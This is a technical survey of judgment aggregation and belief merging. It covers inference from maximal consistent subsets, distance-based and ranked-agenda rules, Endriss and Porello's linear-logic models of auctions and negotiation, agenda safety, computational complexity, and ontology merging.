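A court that has accepted p, q and ¬(p∧q) must drop one of them. To choose which one, it has to compare the three judgments, which independence forbids. Some newer rules therefore give up independence. They treat the majority's judgments as possibly inconsistent premises and differ in what they let the group infer from them.

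### Cautious and bold inference

Logicians worked on this problem before anyone connected it with voting. In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed reasoning from the maximal consistent subsets of a set of premises. A consistent subset is maximal if adding any other premise would make it inconsistent. In present-day terms, a conclusion follows cautiously if every maximal consistent subset entails it, and boldly if at least one does.

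The court's three maximal consistent subsets, described in the first section, each entail the full judgment set of one judge. A conclusion therefore follows cautiously only if all three judges accept it, and no proposition on the agenda meets that condition. But each judge accepts at least one of p and q, so all three are committed to p∨q. The cautious conclusions are p∨q and whatever follows from it, so the court learns only that at least one of the two conditions for liability holds. Bold inference yields too much, because every proposition on the agenda follows boldly and so does its negation. The court would therefore have an argument for either verdict.

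Supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vagueness, works much like cautious inference. It counts a sentence as true if the sentence is true on every admissible reading of its words. A 19th-century New York court had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. It was on a colloquial reading of "fish" but not on a scientific one, so a supervaluationist would call the claim neither true nor false. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, treat such readings as voters, which makes supervaluationism the unanimity rule. They prove that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: it is independent, its results are deductively closed, it adopts any judgment set on which all voters agree, and it gives each voter some influence on some profile. The last condition excludes the smaller oligarchies. It also excludes the rule for infinite groups that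 accepts whatever all but finitely many voters accept, because no single voter can ever change that rule's result.

For the three judges, the unanimity rule and cautious inference agree on p∨q. They can differ when a majority outvotes someone, because cautious inference starts from the majority's judgments and sets them aside only where they conflict with one another. In a court of nine where three judges accept both p and q, two accept only p, two accept only q, and two accept neither, the majority again accepts p, q and ¬(p∧q). So p∨q follows by cautious inference, although two judges reject it.

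### Four ways to choose a result

A court needs a verdict, and p∨q doesn't give it one. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, compare many rules that return complete and consistent judgment sets. Four of them are central:

- The maximal-subset rule returns every judgment set that completes a maximal consistent subset of the majority's judgments. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests doing this by hand, covering columns of the majority's row with a strip of paper.
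- The maximum-cardinality rule uses only the largest of these subsets, so it overrides the majority on as few propositions as possible.
- The ranked-agenda rule goes through the propositions from the most votes to the fewest, and accepts each one that is consistent with those it has already accepted.
- The distance-based rule, also known as the median rule, returns the consistent and complete judgment set J that minimizes d(J, J₁) + … + d(J, Jₙ). Here d is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two judgment sets give different answers.

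On each question a member either agrees or disagrees with J, so minimizing the total distance is the same as maximizing the number of agreements. Dietrich (2011), in *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation*, describes the last rule as a points system. Each member gives one point to every proposition they accept, and the consistent judgment set with the most points wins.

For the original court, the distances are as follows.

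| Possible result | From judge 1 | From judge 2 | From judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, p∧q | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p, ¬q, ¬(p∧q) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ¬p, q, ¬(p∧q) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| ¬p, ¬q, ¬(p∧q) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority's own judgment set would have a total of 3, but it is inconsistent. Three results tie at 4. The other rules produce the same tie, because each majority judgment has two votes and any two of the three judgments are consistent. The tied results again have p∨q in common.

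In a court of seven, three judges accept p, q and p∧q, two accept only p, and two accept only q. The votes are five for p, five for q and four for ¬(p∧q), so the majority's judgment set is the same as before.

| Possible result | From the three who accept all | From the two who accept only p | From the two who accept only q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, p∧q | 3 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 8 |
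| p, ¬q, ¬(p∧q) | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| ¬p, q, ¬(p∧q) | 3 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 10 |
| ¬p, ¬q, ¬(p∧q) | 3 × 3 | 2 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 13 |

The distance-based rule now gives a verdict of liable. So does the ranked-agenda rule, which accepts p and q first and then has to skip ¬(p∧q). The maximum-cardinality rule still returns a three-way tie, because it ignores the size of each majority. Four of the seven judges think the defendant is not liable, so anyone who cares mainly about verdicts will dislike a liable verdict. The argument for it is that any other consistent result would override at least one majority of five.

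Nehring and Pivato (2013), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, turn this argument into a principle: smaller majorities should yield to larger ones. The principle does not always settle the matter, as an example from Lang and colleagues shows. (Their version has a fifth proposition, which has no bearing on the others.)

| | p∧r | p∧s | q | p∧q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six voters | accept | accept | accept | accept |
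| Four voters | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Seven voters | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| Votes in favour | 10 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

The majority accepts the first three propositions and rejects p∧q, which is inconsistent. The rules disagree about what to do:

| Result | Majority judgments kept | Total agreements | Rules that return it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all four | 3 | 39 | maximal-subset, maximum-cardinality, distance-based |
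| Accept only p∧r and p∧s | 3 | 35 | maximal-subset, maximum-cardinality |
| Accept only q | 2 | 38 | maximal-subset, ranked-agenda |

Nehring and Pivato's principle eliminates the second result, which overrides a majority of 13 for q to keep one of 11 against p∧q. It allows the other two. Accepting all four overrides one majority of 11, while accepting only q overrides two majorities of 10. Choosing between them requires deciding whether two majorities of 10 outweigh one of 11, and neither logic nor the idea of majority rule determines that.

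The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an objection to counting each proposition once, which Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins raised in 2012. If two judges both accept q, they can disagree about p∧q only because they disagree about p, yet the Hamming distance counts two disagreements. Duddy and Piggins instead count the fewest logically coherent changes that turn one judgment set into the other. Judge 1 is then one change away from each colleague, while judges 2 and 3 are two changes apart. This breaks the tie in the court of three, because accepting everything has a total distance of 2 and accepting just one premise has a total of 3.

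Dietrich's "reversal scoring" breaks the tie the other way. A proposition earns as many points from a supporter as the number of judgments the supporter would have to change to reject it. Judge 2 gives one point to p, since rejecting p requires no other change, but two points to ¬(p∧q). Accepting everything then scores 8 and each one-premise result scores 9, so the defendant wins. Two reasonable ways of allowing for logical connections therefore lead to opposite verdicts. Lang and colleagues show that both methods can also override a consistent majority, and even a unanimous judgment, which is a worse fault than the double counting they avoid.

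### Belief merging

Computer scientists reached distance-based rules from another direction, while looking for ways to combine databases and expert opinions that conflict. In belief merging, each source i has a belief base Kᵢ, a consistent set of formulas. An integrity constraint IC is a formula that the merged beliefs must satisfy, whatever the sources believe. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed the standard framework from 1998 onwards. Among other things, it requires that:

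- the merged base entails IC, and is consistent if IC is;
- if the sources' beliefs are jointly consistent with IC, merging simply combines them all;
- replacing a base by a logically equivalent one makes no difference;
- merging two bases that both satisfy IC favours neither of them.

A distance-based operator takes every assignment of truth values to the atomic propositions that makes IC true, adds up its distances from the bases, and keeps the assignments with the smallest total. The merged base entails whatever is true in all of those, so cautious inference is built into belief merging. For the court, let r be "the defendant is liable" and let IC be r↔(p∧q). The distances are those in the three-judge table, so three assignments tie. A judgment aggregation rule would leave the court to break the tie, but a merging operator returns a single belief, that p∨q is true, along with the constraint.

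Older methods pooled all the formulas and looked for maximal consistent subsets, which discards the number of sources that hold each belief. Suppose two medical experts say that vaccines A and B both work in older patients. A third says that D works but A doesn't, and a fourth says that A works and that C works if B does. Some maximal consistent subsets include the claim that A works and others include its denial, so cautious inference leaves the question open, even though three of the four experts say that A works. Under the distance-based operator, the conclusion is that all four vaccines work, which contradicts the experts on only one point. The results of the older methods also depended on wording. Pooling {a, b} with {¬b} gives a as a cautious conclusion, but pooling the equivalent {a∧b} with {¬b} does not.

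Belief merging has no agenda. Sources report whatever they believe, may have no view on some matters, and may even violate the constraint. The result still depends on how the problem is described. If the judges' bases mention only p and q, and the court works out liability afterwards, the assignment that makes both true has a total distance of 2, while making only one of them true gives 3, so the defendant is liable. The three-way tie arose because r was a further atomic proposition on which the judges could differ.

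Some merging operators minimize the largest distance to any one source instead of the sum. If two friends want to give someone both a book and a dinner, and a third wants to give neither, minimizing the sum leads to both presents. Minimizing the largest distance leads to just one, so each friend disagrees with the result about one present. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) distinguishes protecting the worst-off member from satisfying members equally, and proves that no rule can always do both. Minimizing the largest distance also ignores how many members hold each view. In the court of seven, the three results that tied in the court of three tie again, because each is at most two away from every judge.

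### Constraints on members and on outcomes

Most work on judgment aggregation requires the group to obey the same constraints as its members. *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints* (Endriss 2018) distinguishes rationality constraints, which limit the judgments that members may submit, from feasibility constraints, which limit what the group may decide. In Endriss's example, a town council votes on three projects but can afford only two.

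| | School | Summer festival | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Councillor 2 | no | no | yes |
| Councillor 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Councillor 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Councillor 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The councillors are only required to support at least one project each, so councillor 5 is rational. The majority's decision is still unaffordable. The distance-based rule returns a tie between the school with the festival and the school with parking, with nine agreements each. Endriss suggests that one might prefer the school with parking, because the school with the festival goes against councillor 2 on every project.

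Endriss also determines when majority voting in an odd-sized group always gives a feasible result. First, the rationality constraint must entail the feasibility constraint, since otherwise the members could unanimously support something infeasible. Second, if the feasibility constraint entails an "or" statement that has three or more parts and cannot be shortened, that statement must follow from an "or" statement with at most two parts that the rationality constraint entails. For example, if every member must accept φ₁ or φ₂, at least one of these gets a majority, so the group always satisfies "φ₁ or φ₂ or φ₃". If members need only accept one of the three, each proposition may get a third of the votes, and the group rejects them all. When both constraints are the same, the theorem reduces to the median property.

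The distinction also clarifies how voting rules are related. If members submit rankings and the outcome is either a ranking or just a winner with all other options tied below it, three of the rules above become six familiar voting rules.

| The outcome is | Maximal-subset | Maximum-cardinality | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ranking | Top Cycle | Slater | Kemeny |
| a winner | Uncovered Set | Copeland | Borda |

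Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. Borda's rule gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. If the outcome only ranks x above every other option, a voter agrees with it once for each option he or she ranks below x, so these agreements add up to x's Borda score. All the other comparisons contribute the same amount whichever option wins, so the option with the most Borda points also gives the most agreements. Both rules therefore maximize agreement with the voters and differ only in whether the outcome must be a full ranking or just a winner.

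### How far the analogy with nonmonotonic inference goes

Inference from maximal consistent subsets is nonmonotonic, meaning that adding a premise can remove a conclusion. One can cautiously infer p∧q from p and q, but not from p, q and ¬(p∧q), so weakening fails. The cautious conclusions are always consistent and deductively closed, so they form a coherent view, though often an uninformative one.

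The analogy is close for the maximal-subset and maximum-cardinality rules, which in an odd-sized group depend only on which propositions won a majority. It is looser for the ranked-agenda and distance-based rules, which give the courts of three and seven different results even though both majorities accept the same propositions. As an inference, the ranked-agenda rule requires premises ranked by priority, a kind of reasoning that computer scientists have also studied for databases. The distance-based rule requires premises with numerical weights that can be added, which is further from ordinary logic.

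Most nonmonotonic logicians want a group's other conclusions to stay the same when it adds a conclusion to its premises. The counterpart in voting is to add a question to the agenda when all the group's results already entail the same answer to it. If a majority of an odd-sized group also gives that answer, all four rules keep their results. If the majority disagrees with the inferred answer, the results may change. For example, when p∧s is removed from the 17 voters' agenda, the distance-based rule accepts only q, with 31 agreements against 29 for accepting everything. Accepting q and rejecting p∧q entails that p is false, and therefore that p∧s is false. But ten of the voters accept p∧s, and when it is put back on the agenda, the rule switches to accepting everything.

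The group's conclusions depend on which settled questions someone chose to put to a vote. A logician could explain the new conclusion by counting the vote on p∧s as a new premise, but the premises would then include answers to questions that the group had already settled.

A similar problem arises when the members learn something new. They could revise their own judgments and vote again, or revise the group's judgments directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and List (2024) studied the conditions under which both methods lead to the same result, and found another impossibility theorem.

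### What a group loses with independence

Without independence, a chair can change a decision by changing the agenda, just as adding p∧s changed the decision of the 17 voters. The distance-based rule also takes much more computation than a simple vote.

Some of these rules can overrule a unanimous judgment. In an example from Lang and colleagues, three voters all accept p. They also judge q, r and "if p then q or r". The first voter accepts q and the conditional, the second accepts r and the conditional, and the third rejects all three. The majority therefore accepts p and the conditional but rejects q and r, which is inconsistent. If there are three such sets of propositions, each with its own q and r and the same pattern of votes, keeping p means overriding one majority judgment in each set, while rejecting p overrides only one in total. The maximum-cardinality rule therefore rejects p.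 With a fourth set, the distance-based rule rejects it too, because rejecting p loses three agreements with the voters, while keeping it loses a net four. The ranked-agenda rule considers unanimous judgments first and so always keeps them, which is a good reason to prefer it.

Members may also gain by lying. In the court of three, suppose judge 2 cares mainly about the verdict and pretends to reject p as well as q. The reported majority is then {¬p, q, ¬(p∧q)}, which is consistent, so all four rules adopt it. The lie turns a three-way tie, which might have ended in liability, into a certain win for the defendant. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that a rule prevents manipulation, whatever propositions the members care about, if and only if it is independent and monotonic. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), they extend the problem to numerical estimates and find that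 preventing manipulation again means settling each issue separately, so the group's estimates can again be inconsistent. In one of their examples, three experts estimate productivity, employment and GDP. The median estimates of the first two imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion.

Judge 2 benefits from lying only if the verdict matters more to judge 2 than the findings, because the court then rejects judge 2's true opinion on both p and q. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer 2026) shows that, when the judgments are preferences, voters can have a reason to lie even if they simply want the group's ranking to be close to their own. Lederer measures closeness by the number of pairs of options on which two rankings agree. With up to three options, Kemeny's rule with suitable tie-breaking gives no voter a reason to lie. With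 four or more options and enough voters, every rule that adopts the majority's ranking whenever there is one gives some voter a reason to lie.

Lederer also proves that, for certain numbers of voters, no rule for four or more options can combine anonymity and respect for unanimous preferences with protection against this kind of lying. A computer found the proof, whose smallest known version involves about 200 profiles, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked the theorem. With ten options, a voter under Kemeny's rule can in the worst case, by lying, get an outcome that agrees with his or her true ranking on at least 35 times as many pairs. The voter would need to know a lot about the other votes to exploit such an extreme case. Kemeny's rule does satisfy a weaker condition, under which no lie can produce a ranking between the voter's true ranking and the honest outcome.

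Lederer's alternative, the Minimal Compromise rule, orders the options by the worst position any voter gives them. With ten options, the rule limits the gain from lying to a factor of eight. But a single voter can send an option to the bottom group by ranking it last, even if everybody else ranks it first.

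## The joint work of Endriss and Porello (2010–2014)

Ulle Endriss and Daniele Porello began writing together at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. In two 2010 papers, they turned group members' preferences into premises and derived the group's decision from them by proof. In the rest of their joint work, the voting rule is an ordinary function, and they use logic to check its results.

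### Auctions as proofs

In a combinatorial auction people bid on bundles of goods, so somebody who wants a left shoe only together with the right one can say so. The auctioneer then looks for the combination of bids that raises the most money. Porello and Endriss (2010), in *Modelling Combinatorial Auctions in Linear Logic*, write the goods and the bids as formulas of linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats premises as resources that a proof uses up. It drops weakening, and also contraction, the rule that lets a proof use the same premise more than once. Without these two rules the usual "and" splits into different connectives, and "if" acquires a new meaning:

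- A⊗B means one A and one B together.
- A&B means either A or B, whichever the proof needs, but not both.
- A⊸B means that one can give up an A to get a B.

Let u be one unit of money and uᵏ be k units, that is, u⊗…⊗u. Suppose a bidder will pay one unit for two copies of p, and three units for a p and a q. The bid is

((p⊗p)⊸u) ⊗ ((p⊗q)⊸u³).

What the bidder pays is the largest amount that one can prove from the bid and the goods received:

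| Goods received | Payment |
|---|---|
| p | 0 |
| p, p | 1 |
| p, q | 3 |
| p, p, q | 3 |
| p, p, p, q | 4 |

Two copies of p and one q earn only three units, because accepting both offers takes three copies of p. If & replaced the middle ⊗, the bidder would accept at most one offer, and the value in the last row would fall to 3. An offer of the form p⊸(p⊗u) returns the good after payment, so the good can also count towards the same bidder's other offers.

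Porello and Endriss usput weakening back in most cases because a bidder who receives more than the bid asks for can throw the surplus away. They show that bids built with & can then express exactly the valuations in which extra goods never lower the value of a bundle. Without weakening, such bids can express any valuation. The first section compared weakening with the monotonicity of voting rules, and for bids the link between weakening and monotonicity is a theorem. Contraction must stay out because it would let the auctioneer sell one painting to two people or count one unit of money as a hundred.

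To find an allocation, the auctioneer also needs premises that assign the goods. With p₁ meaning "bidder 1 gets p" and p₂ meaning "bidder 2 gets p", the formula (p⊸p₁)&(p⊸p₂) allows p to go to either bidder but not both. Apart from the numbers, the following example comes from the companion paper by Porello and Endriss, *Modelling Multilateral Negotiation in Linear Logic*. The auctioneer has p, q and r. Bidder 1 offers two units for r, and bidder 2 offers three units for p and q together.

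1. From p and (p⊸p₁)&(p⊸p₂), infer p₂.
2. From q and its assignment formula, infer q₂.
3. From r and its assignment formula, infer r₁.
4. From p₂, q₂ and bidder 2's bid (p₂⊗q₂)⊸u³, infer u³.
5. From r₁ and bidder 1's bid r₁⊸u², infer u².
6. Combine the payments to get u⁵.

Steps 1 to 3 are the allocation. Suppose bidder 1 now also offers two units for p. A different proof can assign p to bidder 1, but it yields only u⁴, because bidder 2 pays nothing for q alone. No proof yields u⁷, which would require using p twice.

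Porello and Endriss prove that this correspondence is general. The goods, the assignment formulas and all the bids go on the left of a sequent, and uᵏ goes on the right. Every allocation that raises k units gives a proof of the sequent, and every proof contains an allocation that raises at least k, because weakening can discard money too. The maximum revenue is therefore the largest k for which the sequent is provable.

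The benefit of Endriss and Porello's approach is that one framework covers many kinds of auction, including auctions of services that turn some goods into others. If the auctioneer has p and wants r and s, one bidder may offer to turn p into r and t, and another may offer to turn t into s and p. A proof that applies the two bids in that order yields r and s, and also returns p. Endriss and Porello don't suggest running auctions with a theorem prover, since specialized optimization algorithms do that better.

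### Deals as proofs

In the negotiation paper there is no auctioneer. The agents start with some goods and exchange them, and a deal is again a formula. The formula p₁⊸p₂ means that agent 1 gives p to agent 2, and (p₁⊸p₂)⊗(q₂⊸q₁) is a swap. A deal leads from one allocation to another if the first allocation and the deal together entail the second:

p₁, q₂, r₃, (p₁⊸p₂)⊗(q₂⊸q₁) ⊢ p₂⊗q₁⊗r₃.

Agent 3 keeps its good. In classical logic, p₁ would also remain true after the swap, so agent 1 would still have p after giving it away.

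Porello and Endriss also use linear logic to express when agents would agree to a deal. When agents can exchange money, a deal is individually rational if some set of payments that sum to zero leaves nobody worse off and at least one agent better off by a full unit. In their example, a deal changes the value of three agents' goods as follows.

| | Value before | Value after | Payment | Value after payment |
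|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 15 | pays 6 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 10 | pays 2 | 8 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 5 | receives 8 | 13 |

Agent 3 would refuse the deal without compensation. All values are whole numbers, and Endriss and Porello prove that a deal is individually rational exactly when it raises the total value by at least one unit. Some single deal always leads to the best allocation, so agents who keep making rational deals will reach the highest possible total. The number of deals they need is at most the difference between that total and the initial one. This assumes that they can find and agree on deals of any size, which is hard for a large group.

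In both papers, the group's decision is the conclusion of a proof whose premises come from the members. But the proof shows only that a certain revenue or allocation is possible. To establish that five units is the most the auctioneer can get, one must also show that no proof of u⁶ exists. The aim of maximizing the sum comes from outside the logic. The premises are offers, which are neither true nor false, so the question of whether they are consistent does not arise.

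### Which agendas are safe

Endriss and Porello worked with Umberto Grandi on consistency. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2010) ask when all the rules in a class give consistent results on an agenda. They call such an agenda safe for the class. The dictatorship theorems of earlier sections instead determine whether an agenda allows at least one acceptable rule. A longer article of the same name (Endriss, Grandi and Porello 2014), which first came out in 2012, gives the conditions for safety for several classes. Safety matters to someone who knows the agenda and a few properties of the rule but not the exact rule, such as the designer of a system in which other people's software agents will vote.

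An agenda that is safe for majority voting need not be safe for other rules. The agenda consisting of p, p∧q and their negations has the median property, so it is safe for majority voting in an odd-sized group.

| | p | p∧q |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | accepts | accepts |
| Member 2 | accepts | rejects |
| Member 3 | rejects | rejects |
| Majority voting | accepts | rejects |
| Accept whatever at most one member accepts | rejects | accepts |
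| Accept whatever an odd number of members accept | rejects | accepts |

The last two rules yield ¬p and p∧q, which contradict each other. Both are systematic and treat all members alike. The first is perverse because it also accepts propositions that no member accepts. The odd-number rule, familiar from the agenda of p, q and p↔q, respects unanimity but is not monotonic, so here it rejects p because p has one more supporter than p∧q.

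Safety for such rules needs stricter versions of the median property. Leaving aside propositions that contradict themselves, these are:

- the k-median property: every inconsistent subset of the agenda has an inconsistent subset with at most k members (for k = 2 this is the median property);
- the simplified median property: every inconsistent subset contains two propositions of which one is logically equivalent to the negation of the other;
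- the syntactic simplified median property: every inconsistent subset contains some φ together with ¬φ itself.

The next table gives the main results for groups with an odd number of members. Except in the last row, the rules must always accept either a proposition or its negation, but not both.

| Class of rules | The agenda is safe exactly when it has |
|---|---|
| Anonymity, systematicity and monotonicity (only majority voting) | the median property |
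| Anonymity, unanimity and systematicity | the simplified median property |
| Anonymity, unanimity and neutrality | the simplified median property |
| Anonymity, unanimity and independence | the syntactic simplified median property |
| The same quota m for every proposition, with m > n − n/k | the k-median property |

The first and last rows restate the theorems of Nehring and Puppe and of Dietrich and List. The last row is exact only if the guarantee must hold for groups of every size. In a court of nine, for instance, seven votes are enough whether the minimally inconsistent sets have three members or four.

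The median property allows any inference from a single premise, but the simplified property allows only inferences between equivalent propositions, such as from p to p∧p and back. These are harmless under a neutral rule, because equivalent propositions have the same supporters. The syntactic property rules out these inferences too. An independent rule that is not neutral might require just one vote for "there was a contract" but all three votes for "a contract existed". If only one judge thinks there was a contract, the court then accepts the first sentence and denies the second.

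Endriss and colleagues conclude that only very simple agendas are safe. This is less damaging than it sounds for the second row, because majority voting is the only monotonic rule in that class and hardly anyone would use the others. It is more serious for the fourth row, where even a monotonic rule can accept both p∧q and ¬p. An example is the rule that requires three votes for p and one for p∧q.

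### How hard the computations are

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if a "yes" answer can be checked that quickly, given suitable evidence. The standard example of a problem in NP is deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true. One row of the truth table where the formula is true is enough evidence, but a formula with n atomic propositions has 2ⁿ rows. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

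Two of the results involve higher classes, which are defined using an oracle, a device that answers any question in NP at once. A problem is in Θ₂ᵖ ("theta-two-p") if a fast algorithm can solve it by asking the oracle a number of questions that grows only logarithmically with the input's size. It is in Π₂ᵖ ("pi-two-p") if a fast algorithm can check a "no" answer using suitable evidence and the oracle. Problems in Π₂ᵖ typically have the form "for every x, is there a y such that …?" As with NP, the complete problems of a class are its hardest.

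| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Finding the result of a quota rule, including majority voting | in P |
| Finding the result of the premise-based procedure | in P |
| Finding the result of the distance-based rule | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Deciding whether a member can manipulate the premise-based procedure | NP-complete |
| Deciding whether an agenda is safe, for any class in the previous table | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

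In this version of the premise-based procedure, the members vote on all the atomic propositions. It is easy to count those votes and work out every other formula from the results.

For the distance-based rule, the question is whether, for a given number K, some consistent and complete judgment set has a total distance of at most K from the members' judgments. This question is in NP, and repeatedly halving the range of possible values finds the smallest K for which the answer is yes. In a court of seven that votes on three propositions, the total lies between 0 and 21, so five questions are enough. One more question determines whether some closest judgment set contains a given proposition.

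To show that the first of these questions is in NP, Endriss and colleagues translate logic into arithmetic. Let x, y and z be 1 or 0 according to whether a judge accepts p, q and p∧q. The judge is consistent if z ≤ x, z ≤ y and x + y ≤ z + 1. In the original court, the averages of x, y and z are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which satisfy all three inequalities because each judge's values do. Majority voting rounds these averages to 1, 1 and 0, which violate the third inequality.

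The proof that the problem is Θ₂ᵖ-hard uses Kemeny's rule for rankings, whose complexity was already known. The agenda contains the comparisons between m options and the axioms of a ranking, such as transitivity. Every voter accepts the axioms, and each axiom appears in m² + 1 different wordings. Rejecting an axiom would therefore lose more agreement with the voters than any change in the ranking could gain, so the group always accepts the axioms, which makes them work like rules of inference.

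In 2015 Endriss and Ronald de Haan showed that finding the result under the maximum-cardinality rule is also a Θ₂ᵖ-level problem. The ranked-agenda rule is harder, because each proposition must be checked against those already accepted, so the questions to the oracle must be asked in sequence. It is harder still if ties between propositions may be broken in any order, since one must then search for an order that gets a given proposition accepted.

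Complexity might be useful as a barrier to manipulation. Endriss and colleagues assume that each member wants the group's judgments to differ from his or her own on as few formulas as possible. To prove that manipulation is hard, they take any formula φ with atomic propositions p₁, …, pₘ and use it to construct a judgment problem for a group of three. The agenda contains p₁, …, pₘ, two new atomic propositions, a and b, and m + 2 wordings of the formula a∨(φ∧b).

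| | p₁, …, pₘ | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Member 2 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Member 3 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Member 3 accepts a, and therefore all the copies of the long formula. The group rejects a and b, and therefore all the copies, so it differs from member 3 on m + 3 propositions. Member 3 cannot get a accepted but has the deciding vote on everything else. By pretending to accept b, and by voting on p₁, …, pₘ in a way that makes φ true, member 3 can get every copy accepted. The group then differs from member 3 on at most m + 2 propositions. The lie works exactly when φ can be true, so deciding whether member 3 can gain by lying is as hard as deciding whether φ can be true.

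NP-hardness offers little protection against manipulation in practice because it concerns the worst case. Endriss and colleagues cite studies of elections in which algorithms solved similar NP-hard manipulation problems quickly. A judge in a court with three questions can try all possible votes. The manipulation problem does not arise under quota rules, which are independent and monotonic.

Checking safety directly has the "for every … is there …" form: for every inconsistent subset of the agenda, is there a small inconsistent subset inside it? An agenda lacks the median property if it has an inconsistent subset that contains no inconsistent subset of one or two members. Confirming this for a set of 20 members takes one question to the oracle about the whole set and 210 about its small subsets, but finding such a set is harder. Endriss and colleagues suggest using existing solvers for formulas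 with "for all" and "there is", so checking a large agenda may still be feasible.

### When silence is not denial

The work on safety requires every member to answer every question. Porello and Endriss (2014) drop this requirement in *Ontology merging as social choice*. In computer science, an ontology is a set of formulas that describes a subject, with definitions such as "a mother is a female parent" and facts such as "Kim is a parent". Merging ontologies is a kind of voting in which each ontology counts as a vote for the formulas it contains.

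Porello and Endriss adopt the "open world assumption", under which a formula's absence from a source does not count as a rejection. A medical database, for example, has no entry on most of botany. The agenda doesn't have to contain negations, because the usual languages for ontologies cannot express the negation of a definition. Completeness therefore makes no sense as a requirement, and they also do not require the sources to be deductively closed.

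This changes the contradiction from the first section. Suppose three sources all contain the definition of a mother and the following facts.

| | Kim is a parent | Kim is female | Kim is a mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | includes | includes | includes |
| Source 2 | includes | omits | omits |
| Source 3 | omits | includes | omits |
| Majority | includes | includes | omits |

The votes follow the same pattern as in the court example, but the majority's ontology is consistent. It omits the statement that Kim is a mother, although this follows from the statements it includes. It would be contradictory only if it contained an explicit denial, for example if sources 2 and 3 also put Kim in a category that excludes mothers.

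Two properties replace completeness. An aggregation rule is exhaustive if adding any other formula from the sources would make the result inconsistent. It is group-closed if the result includes every formula from the sources that follows from it. A consistent, exhaustive rule is always group-closed. Group closure is also a reason not to count a source's omission of a formula as a vote against it. Suppose two formulas are logically equivalent, and some sources include only the first while the rest include only the second. A rule that treats inclusion and omission symmetrically must accept exactly one of the two, but group closure requires it to accept both.

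Unanimity becomes ambiguous because sources need not state everything that follows from what they say. Suppose three sources agree that "film", "movie" and "motion picture" mean the same. The first lists a work as a film, the second as a movie and the third as a motion picture. Only one source states each of these facts, so majority voting accepts none of them, even though all three sources imply that the work is a film. Porello and Endriss call a rule semantically unanimous if its result entails everything that all the sources entail.

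Endriss and Porello prove that only two kinds of rule satisfy this reasonable demand together with anonymity, neutrality and independence on all agendas. One accepts everything that any source includes, and the other accepts the whole agenda regardless of the sources. With three sources, the other conditions make acceptance depend only on the number of supporters. The film example shows that one supporter must be enough. If each source instead includes two facts, so that every fact has two supporters, the same reasoning shows that two must be enough. Three must be enough because the sources are then unanimous. The rule may still accept or reject formulas with no supporters, which gives the two kinds of rule.

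When the sources disagree, both rules can give inconsistent results, so neither is usable. Independence is again the condition to give up, since a sensible editor would notice that the three entries on the film have the same meaning.

Porello and Endriss allow a merged ontology to entail statements that no single source entails. If one source contains only the statement that Kim is a parent and another only the statement that Kim is female, the merged ontology can entail that Kim is a mother. Combining premises from different people caused the trouble in the court, but combining statements from different sources is a reason to merge ontologies.

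### Which inferences survive a vote

In papers from 2010 onwards, Grandi and Endriss studied the same problem one inference at a time. The members answer yes or no on several issues. An integrity constraint, which is a formula of propositional logic, specifies which combinations of answers are allowed. A voting rule preserves the constraint if the group's answers satisfy it whenever every member's answers do. The constraint p→q corresponds to the inference from p to q, so finding which constraints a rule preserves also shows which inferences hold for the group whenever they hold for every member.

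Several familiar conditions on voting rules turn out to be conditions about preserving inferences.

| Constraints preserved | Rules that preserve all of them |
|---|---|
| p and ¬p, for each issue p | those that follow every unanimous answer |
| p↔q, for any two issues | those that satisfy neutrality |
| p→q, for any two issues | those that accept q whenever they accept p and all of p's supporters also support q |
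| every constraint | those that always copy the answers of some member |

In the second row, if every member's answers satisfy p↔q, then the same members accept p and q, so neutrality requires the group to accept both or neither. The odd-number rule satisfies the second row but not the third, which is why it failed on p and p∧q. Majority voting in an odd-sized group satisfies the first three rows. It preserves exactly the constraints equivalent to a list of "or" statements with at most two parts each, in line with the median property. The legal doctrine r↔(p∧q) isn't among them because the inference from p and q to r requires a statement with three parts, "not p, or not q, or r".

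The last row holds because, if a rule ever produces a set of answers that no member gave, every member satisfies the constraint that forbids only that set, but the group violates it.

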